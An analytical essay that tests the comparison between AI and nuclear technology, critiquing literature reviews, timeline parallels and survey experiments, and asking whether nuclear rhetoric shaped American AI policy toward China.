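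Hatz's main finding is that writers use the comparison for three purposes, none of which requires AI to closely resemble nuclear technology. It supplies a vocabulary for strategy, including deterrence and stability, and offers warnings about what fails. It also widens the range of policies people will consider, because officials once seriously proposed that nations hand atomic energy to a world authority. Critics who list differences between the two technologies therefore miss much of the point. A difference can even be instructive, as when it shows that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

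Her selection rules favour this conclusion, because they would have excluded a paper that only called the comparison misleading and recommended nothing. Most of the 43 works come from people who already thought the nuclear record worth studying, so it is unsurprising that they found it useful. The review is good evidence of how scholars use the comparison, but weaker evidence that it leads them to better conclusions.

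Two of the three purposes also depend more than Hatz suggests on the similarity between AI and nuclear technology, because borrowed terms carry assumptions. For example, the name "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" suggests a stability that a policy of preventive sabotage does not have.

Warnings about failure are forecasts, and they can turn out wrong. Someone who says an AI plan will fail because the Baruch Plan did is predicting that rivals will react to AI as Stalin reacted to the bomb, which requires the two cases to be alike in that respect. The claim that an IAEA for AI would fail because software is harder to inspect than uranium is also a prediction, but it is based on a difference between the cases. Hatz's defence therefore still relies on prediction more than it seems to, and this part of it can be scored like other forecasts.

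Only the widening of options involves no prediction. It is a real benefit, but it helps bad ideas as well as good ones. The nuclear history that makes a world authority thinkable also made it easier for a congressional commission to recommend a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI in 2024.

### One case proves little

Hatz also reports a more modest defence from Ord and from Zaidi and Dafoe. They argue that nuclear technology is a single case that nobody can rerun, and that a similar process might turn out differently. One might add that AI is a single case too, so a failed forecast about AI is weak evidence about whether nuclear history is a good guide in general.

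The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a simple rule for reasoning from few cases. If something happened in *s* of *n* cases, the estimated chance that it happens in the next is

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

Under Laplace's rule of succession, someone who knows only that the United States monopolised nuclear technology would estimate a 2/3 chance that it monopolises the next such technology. Someone who counts all four technologies in the Belfer study, of which the government monopolised one, would estimate 2/6, or a third. If AI then counts as a failure to monopolise, the estimates fall to 2/4 and 2/7.

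The rule treats all the cases as equally relevant, which people dispute, so the numbers are only rough. They do show that one case cannot justify much confidence before the event, either. The defence works for an author who said that a state monopoly was possible, but not for one who was sure of it.

Nuclear history might also have gone differently. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, expected that eight more states might have the bomb by 1973. Two of them did by then, China and Israel, though Israel has never admitted it. Negotiations on the NPT started in earnest only in 1965, when many officials expected a wave of new nuclear states. Analysts who treat slow proliferation as the normal course for such a technology are relying on hindsight, because it surprised people at the time.

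### Too early to tell

The most common defence is that 2026 corresponds to an early year of the nuclear age, so it is too soon to judge many of the forecasts. Röhrlich gives this some support by noting that it took more than a decade after the Second World War to create the first international nuclear authority.

It is difficult to choose which period of nuclear history to compare with AI. Hatz found that early studies mostly chose the 1940s, while more recent ones prefer the later period of the IAEA, the NPT and arms treaties. *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace* draws on Eisenhower's speech of December 1953. Hatz suspects that the best parallel may be shifting faster than researchers can write about it. That may well be true, but if the parallel changes whenever the evidence does, no evidence can show that it is wrong.

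One way to test the defence is to match nuclear events with their nearest AI counterparts and measure the time between each pair. If AI were following the nuclear calendar with a delay, the gaps would all be about the same.

| Nuclear event | AI counterpart | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|
| State monopoly by law, 1946 | None by 2026 | 80 or more |
| Rival's first bomb, 1949 | DeepSeek's R1, 2025 | 76 |
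| Law opening reactors to licensed companies, 1954 | Informal American control of releases, 2026 | 72 |
| Agency with inspectors, 1957 | None by 2026 | 69 or more |
| Hotline between rivals, 1963 | American-Chinese incident channel, 2026 | 63 |
| Suppliers coordinate export limits, 1978 | Dutch and Japanese controls, 2023 | 45 |

The gaps range from 45 years to more than 80. A defender could reply that AI moves faster than nuclear technology did, but greater speed would not change the order of events. The AI counterpart of the last nuclear event came first, and the counterpart of the first has not happened.

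Some of the pairings are debatable. The United States restricted nuclear exchange on its own from 1946, which one could match with its chip rules of 2022. That pairing gives a delay of 76 years, the same as for the rival's bomb, so 2026 would correspond to 1950. An agency with inspectors would not be due until 2033, so the defence is fair to people who expected one. The defence does not support the forecast of state monopoly, because the law on state ownership was due in 2022.

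To make the defence testable, a defender would have to name AI's equivalent of Hiroshima, say how quickly events should follow it, and list which developments to expect by what dates. They would also have to accept the result without then choosing a different starting event. At the nuclear pace, the main candidates for that event give quite different dates for the same developments.

- **ChatGPT, November 2022.** December 2026 corresponds to August 1949, the month of the first Soviet test. An ownership law was due by the end of 2023 and did not come.
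- **Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026.** An ownership law is due by April 2027, and no rival should match the model until 2030. If the lag in hacking ability holds for this model, open models should match it around the end of 2026, more than three years early.
- **Eisenhower's speech as the present moment.** Hiroshima would correspond to August 2018 and the ownership law would be seven years overdue. A statute licensing private developers would be due around September 2027, and an agency with inspectors in 2030.
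- **No Hiroshima yet.** Nothing is due, and no event could count against the claim.

The last version of the comparison calls for the most caution. It may be true, since AI could still produce a shock on the scale of 1945. But it predicts nothing about any particular year, and its defenders should stop citing export controls or licensing as early signs that AI is following the nuclear path.

### Did the comparison bring about what it predicted?

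A defender might also say that the comparison mattered because officials believed it. But if governments adopted nuclear-style policies because analysts kept telling them that AI was like the bomb, the fact that the forecasts came true is not evidence that the two technologies are alike.

Metaphors can shift policy. LawAI's *AI is Like…*, Maas's survey of 55 comparisons for AI, describes a 2011 experiment on crime. People who read about crime as a "beast" recommended more policing and punishment, while those who read about it as a "virus" put more weight on measures like those used in public health, though most people in both groups still favoured law and order. Maas also thinks that calling the internet "cyberspace", a domain of war like land and sea, helped produce the US military's Cyber Command. Comparing AI governance to the IAEA likewise affects whether people think a global agency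 is feasible.

American officials talk about AI in nuclear terms. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes an Energy Department post declaring that "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN." But the department's Genesis Mission spent a tiny fraction of what the technology companies did, and officials invoked the urgency of 1942 without adopting ownership and secrecy laws like those of 1946.

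They also used the race against China as a reason to regulate less. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said the way to win was to out-innovate China and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer, for *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, that in Washington one can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If nuclear language had an effect here, it pushed policy away from the controls the analogy predicted.

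The nuclear analogy was used most directly in a policy dispute in January 2026, when Dario Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). The administration still went ahead with the H200 sales. Jensen Huang later called the comparison "lunacy" and "a lousy analogy", according to NDTV's *Jensen Huang Slams Dario Amodei's Nukes To North Korea AI Chip Analogy*.

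Some commentators thought the comparison had backfired on Anthropic. *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, argues that Anthropic helped build the case for non-proliferation controls on AI, and that the Pentagon then used the same logic to say that a private company could not control such a technology. In Wiblin's summary, Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter Stratechery similarly argues that a company whose product really is like nuclear weapons is building a power base that could rival the armed forces. Gruber (2026) quotes Thompson's conclusion that the company must either accept a subservient position or expect the government to destroy it or remove its chief executive.

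The timing is a problem for this account because Thompson's column and the Takshashila article appeared after the Pentagon's threats and sanctions. They explain Hegseth's decision but cannot have caused it. He publicly demanded that contractors allow any lawful use, which a defence secretary might ask of any supplier. Internal papers showing that officials cited nuclear precedent before they decided would be much better evidence.

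### What the surveys can show

The comparison might also have influenced policy through public opinion. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a January 2019 report on American attitudes to AI, tested this with an experiment on "arms race" messages. Researchers randomly assigned people to read one of three short news articles or none. One article quoted a national security official on staying ahead of China. The other two warned that the race could lead to catastrophic war, one quoting Elon Musk and the other Stephen Hawking. Everyone then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should cooperate with China, even if that meant giving something up.

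The messages changed little, with one exception. The article that quoted Musk reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. The researchers compared three articles on two questions, and if each comparison had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one among the six would be

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%.

The Hawking article carried the same warning of war and had no clear effect, which is another reason for caution.

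The design also cannot isolate the effect of the phrase "arms race", because every participant, including those who read no article, first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Testing the phrase would require a group that never saw it, and testing the nuclear comparison would require a group that read about electricity instead.

A later experiment was too small to help. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* asked 42 people from an online forum's chat group to estimate the chances of American-Chinese cooperation, about half of them after imagining an AI crisis. With 21 people in each group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about

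2.8 × √(2 ÷ 21) ≈ 0.86

standard deviations, which is much larger than a short text usually produces. Mikko, in *Mikko's Shortform*, suggests that people may already support cooperation, and that public opinion is probably not the main obstacle for those who campaign for it.

Polling suggests that Americans' wish to beat China does not depend on beliefs about AI. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership that high. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more or less worried about China's. RAND concluded that the worry comes from broader rivalry with China, which would exist even if nobody had compared AI with the bomb.

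The public is also less committed to the AI race than the officials who cited it as a reason for lighter rules. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in April 2026 that most voters, when forced to choose, preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 22% of adults thought it was not too important or not at all important for the United States to lead the world in AI.
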